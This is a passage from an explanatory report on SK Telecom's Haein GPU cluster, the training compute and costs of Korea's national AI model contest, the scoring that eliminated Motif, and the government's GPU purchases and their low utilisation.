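The network caused problems here too. SK Telecom had planned to use 1,024 H200s for about 75 days, with each doing 384 trillion operations per second. In the first configuration, each GPU did only 95 trillion. The team changed how it split the model, which raised the speed to 261 trillion, and further changes brought it to 302 trillion. This was still a fifth below the plan, so after several days SK Telecom raised the GPU count to 1,536. Pre-training took about 73 days and covered roughly 10 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, that is 2 × 10²⁴ operations,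 about 40% more than Solar Open.

Kim told Asia Economy that GPUs for a model could cost "as much as 100 million won per day", or about $70,000. Over 73 days, that would be 7.3 billion won. The figure is a poor guide to what A.X K1 cost, because he gave it before the run and did not say how many GPUs it covered. Spread over 1,536 GPUs, it comes to about 2,700 won per GPU-hour, far below the 7,000 won or more that the state seems to have paid for rented GPUs. That rate would better fit SK Telecom's 1,500 older A100s, or an internal cost that excludes a rental provider's profit.

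SK Telecom designed the next version, A.X K2, around having 512 B200s for about 70 days, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The report does not name the cluster.

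## 2026: Haein's place in a much larger national build-out

In February 2026 SK Telecom marked Haein's first six months by announcing that the cluster had moved "from initial deployment to stable operations". The company said Haein had made experiments faster and training more efficient, but it published no measurements and no occupancy or revenue figures. The only specific use it mentioned was the government's contest.

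On 5 March SK Telecom announced that Haein had won the prize for best cloud solution at the Global Mobile Awards, according to Asia Business Daily's *[MWC26] SKT's GPU Cluster "Haein" Wins GLOMO Award for Best Cloud Solution* (2026). The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs the awards, so a prize for an operator is weak evidence of how well the cluster works. SK Telecom had won the same category in 2024 for a tool that analyses cloud use and in 2025 for Petasus, the software that divides Haein among tenants.

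On 6 July SK Telecom announced that Haein had passed the government's cloud security test (CSAP), which the Korea Internet & Security Agency runs. 서 reports that the resulting certificate covers infrastructure as a service, meaning the rental of raw computing power, and that Haein met the requirements for separating networks and isolating data. SK Telecom called it the first such certificate for a Korean cloud built on Blackwell GPUs. According to 홍 (2026), in *SKT '해인 클러스터', CSAP 인증 획득..."소버린 AI 시장 공략"*, the company also stressed that Haein passed while in use for the contest.

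SK Telecom wants to use the certificate to sell to public bodies and financial companies. It can now also bid for state GPU rentals without the exception it needed in 2025.

An early public contract nevertheless went to a competitor, Samsung SDS. The state agency that runs the government's computers chose the company to supply its Daegu centre with GPU services over a dedicated line, according to *정부, 민간 AIDC서 GPU서비스 직접 조달…공공 클라우드 개방 가속* (최, 2026). The newspaper called this the first time the government would take GPU services directly from an outside private AI data centre. The Haein rental apparently doesn't count, because the science ministry passed those GPUs on to the contest teams.

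### The contest loses two teams and gains one

The ministry judged the first round on benchmark tests (40%), a review by experts (35%) and trials by users (25%). NC AI came last. The ministry had planned to drop one team, but it also disqualified Naver Cloud, which was also a supplier alongside Haein.

Kan and colleagues explain that Naver had used vision and audio encoders from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Encoders are separate networks that turn pictures and sound into a form the language model can process. The ministry had not made clear beforehand what teams could borrow. After they submitted their models, it decided that they could use foreign designs but had to train every component themselves. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the ministry refused to reinstate Naver.

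The rule suits a contest for models that don't depend on a foreign developer, but Naver had a fair complaint about the timing.

To fill the gap, the ministry held a supplementary competition and chose Motif Technologies, a finalist that had lost in August 2025. Motif had split off from Moreh, a Korean AI software company, only in February 2025. It had fewer than 30 employees and had raised $17 million.

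### How Motif went out

The four teams released new models in July 2026. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in A.X K1, and the company reported an average gain of 32.2 percentage points on 14 benchmarks. LG AI Research also made K-EXAONE much larger. Lim Woo-hyung, the lab's co-head, conceded that the improvement might look modest but argued that small models could not close the gap with the global leaders (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

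The two startups, Upstage and Motif, did better on the benchmarks Kan and colleagues compared, with models less than half the size. Motif 3 was 10 points ahead of Upstage's model on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It also beat the best American open models of the time. Kan and colleagues put Motif 3's computing cost, including experiments, at about $15 million.

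On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. It at first withheld the teams' scores, then published them in full on 27 August after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the results:

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
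| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The full scores suggest that the user trials decided the outcome, although vice minister Ryu Je-myung had said that no single category did. Without the trials, Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated. Without the expert review, Motif would still have come last.

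The scoring also shrank Motif's technical lead. The Intelligence Index was worth 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and Motif got 11.9 of them. If the ministry scaled the index down from 100 points to 25, Motif's 10-point lead over Upstage was worth only 2.5 points in the contest, about half its deficit to the leader in the user trials.

Kan and colleagues call Motif's last place "baffling". They object that the ministry did not explain which tasks the users tried, and that users knew whose model they were testing, which could have favoured famous companies. Name recognition can't fully explain the result, since Upstage is also a startup and its user score was within a point of LG's. Their complaint about the expert scores is stronger, because the ten outside experts graded teams on headings such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", where a large company has an obvious advantage. Kan and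 colleagues also heard that reviewers worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad, although the contest required teams to publish their technology.

The ministry had already answered some of this criticism. Ryu said that Motif's technology was world-class but that its model scored lower on usability. When a team was suspected of tuning its model to the tests, the ministry consulted Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation, so the issue did not affect the scores. Both answers are in 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The ministry later added that it had agreed the criteria with the teams over several meetings and that none had objected to the final version. In these replies, the ministry defended its procedure but didn't explain why the trials weren't blind.

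SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research are now competing for the last two places. The decision is expected in early 2027 according to *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026), but at the end of 2026 according to *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026).

### Whose GPUs did the teams use in 2026?

The state had planned to rent GPUs until mid-2026 and then switch to its own. Haein was still supplying GPUs to companies in the contest in July, according to 서's 21 July article on SK Telecom's AI infrastructure. The rental therefore seems to have lasted about as long as planned.

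In August the ministry promised the three remaining teams more B200s, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*. It mentioned about 1,000 GPUs for the second half of the year but did not make clear whether that was per team or in total. Choi Dong-won, who heads the ministry's AI infrastructure policy, valued the support at about 40 billion won per team, assuming six months' rent.

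The 1,000 GPUs are probably per team. If three teams shared them, each would get about 333, fewer than the 512 B200s of the first round, yet the ministry was announcing an increase. The price is also more consistent with 1,000 per team. For 1,000 GPUs, 40 billion won over six months is about 9,100 won per GPU-hour, a third less than the lower estimate for B200s in 2025. If the three teams shared 1,000, the price would be over 27,000 won per GPU-hour, twice that estimate.

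Three teams with 1,000 B200s each need three times as many as Haein has, so most of the GPUs must come from elsewhere. Choi's wording, "assuming" the GPUs were rented, also suggests that he was pricing machines the state already owned. The state's own GPUs do go to the contest, among other projects, according to *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026). The state had therefore probably stopped renting Haein by the autumn, or needed much less of it, but none of these reports confirms this.

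It is also unclear where Motif's GPUs came from. Kan and colleagues write that it had access to 768 B200s but don't say who supplied them. That is exactly 1.5 times the 512 that the ministry offered each team in 2025, so it may have been the standard allotment for the second round.

The ministry's ban on giving subsidised GPUs to suppliers was due to end by the second half of 2026, and SK Telecom, as one of the three survivors, is now on the list to receive them.

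### The state's own GPUs

The government made two large purchases, and neither put GPUs in SK Telecom's data centres. For the first, in 2025, it chose NHN Cloud, Naver Cloud and Kakao to buy and run about 13,000 GPUs for 1.46 trillion won. The three companies kept some for their own use. The state's share should have been 10,456, according to figures in *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* gives 10,104. The difference of 352 GPUs equals 44 eight-GPU servers, which the operators may be keeping as spares.

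Samsung SDS, Naver Cloud and the cloud company Elice Group were the preferred bidders for the second purchase in May 2026, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹*. The ministry confirmed all three in June. They will install 9,704 GPUs for 2.08 trillion won, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. Most are B300s, an improved version of the B200 with 50% more memory. The rest are from Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation.

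The average price rose from about 110 million won per GPU to 214 million. The chips are better, but the ministry also blamed the rising cost of memory and storage. Those higher component prices helped SK Telecom's sister company SK hynix.

| | GPUs | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haein | Over 1,000 | B200 | Open since August 2025 |
| Motif's GPUs | 768 | B200 | Used for its 2026 contest entry; current use unknown |
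| State purchase of 2025 | 10,104 (state's share) | 7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s | In service |
| State purchase of 2026 | 9,704 | 7,688 B300s and 2,016 Vera Rubin GPUs | 480 B300s in a trial; others due in 2027 |

The rows may overlap, because Motif's GPUs could belong to the state, but the state's B200s alone outnumber Haein's by nearly eight to one.

Haein can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations a year at the efficiency Upstage reached. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is only an upper limit, so some of them may have needed far less. A model at the limit would occupy Haein for about six years. The state's 7,848 B200s could train it in ten months if they were all used for one job at the same efficiency, but they are spread over several clusters and many projects.

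Korean totals for future GPUs should be read with more caution. The government's target is 260,000, but the lawmaker Choi Hyung-du found that about 81% of these are purchases that companies announced for themselves. *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026) adds that the government counts a GPU as "secured" once a contract or order is in place, even if it has not arrived.

The second purchase shows how long the gap can be. Its first 480 B300s went into a free trial on 30 October, with a closing date of 11 December. *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026) reports that small companies, universities and research institutes could borrow one to four servers each. The regular service is to follow in 2027.

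### Half in use

In September 2026 only 51.8% of the state's 10,104 GPUs were in use, Telecompaper reported, citing the Korean news agency Newsis and its industry sources. The state had allocated the GPUs to 215 projects. The 10,104 do not include Haein's GPUs, whose rate of use is unknown.

The ministry came closest to explaining on 1 October, when it answered questions about a different scheme, in which the state rents GPUs from private cloud companies and lends them to industry and others. Of the 478 GPUs allocated under that scheme in 2026, 350 were running at less than half their capacity, according to figures obtained by the lawmaker Kim Woo-young. A ministry official told 남 and 한 that users had been given all the GPUs the state owned, and that some stood idle for a time because researchers need them at different stages of their work. The official did not say how the ministry measures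 use.

That is plausible for a research project, which may spend weeks preparing data between training runs. It is also a reason to share GPUs more flexibly. The ministry intends to reassign GPUs that users underuse, as part of a plan to offer 16,832 in 2027. 이 (2026) reported the plan on 26 November in *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분*.

A shortage of skilled people may be another cause. Training on many GPUs requires engineers who can split up a model and schedule jobs, and small companies and university laboratories often have none. In 2023, when the country had fewer than 2,000 H100s, respondents to a survey of 2,354 Korean AI companies rated the lack of AI staff as a worse problem than the lack of computing power, by 4.25 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. The government has since eased the shortage of computing power much faster than the shortage of staff.

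### SK Telecom's gigawatt plan

SK Telecom is taking a similar risk with its own money. Its technology chief, Chung Suk-geun, told TelecomTV in July that the main tasks ahead were finding power and land, lowering costs, developing new services and securing customers. The company was preparing a service priced by the token, which would suit customers who want to run models without managing GPUs. It was also in talks with potential customers for large amounts of GPU capacity. In August Chung mentioned discussions with global technology companies but named no signed customer (서, 2026, *SKT "AI 경쟁은 인프라 경쟁..2~3년이 골든타임"*).

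Those customers would have to fill far more capacity than Haein has. On 7 June, NVIDIA and SK Telecom announced a gigawatt-scale AI cloud for training and running models, with the first site due to open in 2027 (NVIDIA, 2026). They did not give the number of GPUs or the budget. Kan and colleagues put Motif's 768 B200s at less than 2 megawatts, so Haein probably draws under 3 megawatts, less than 1/300 of a gigawatt.

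SK Telecom could not reach that size by adding more clusters like Haein, which is air-cooled and housed in an existing building in Seoul. Cho Jung-min, a manager in its data centre business, said in October that air cooling reaches its limit at about 50 kilowatts, presumably per rack of servers. New sites therefore need liquid cooling, stronger floors and different power systems. SK Group is looking for most of these sites outside the Seoul region, where land and electricity are easier to get, according to 서 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026] 조정민 SKT 담당 "AI 데이터센터, 냉각부터 입지까지 총체적 변화"*.

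To pay for the expansion, SK Telecom is bringing in outside investors. In July it founded SK Hyper, a wholly owned company that will find and develop sites, and promised it 750 billion won by 2030. It also plans to spin off SK Broadband's data centre and submarine cable businesses into a new company, SK Horizon, by the first quarter of 2027. 박 (2026) reports in *막대한 AI 인프라 투자 규모…GSMA가 SKT 주목한 이유* that SK Telecom will keep 51% and that the American investment firm KKR and a Korean consortium will take the rest. SK Broadband owns the Gasan data centre, which houses Haein, so ownership of the building will probably pass to SK Horizon.

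By late October about 900 people were working at the construction site of SK Telecom's AI data centre in Ulsan, in the south-east. A data centre in the south-west with OpenAI was still under discussion, and another in Vietnam was under review.
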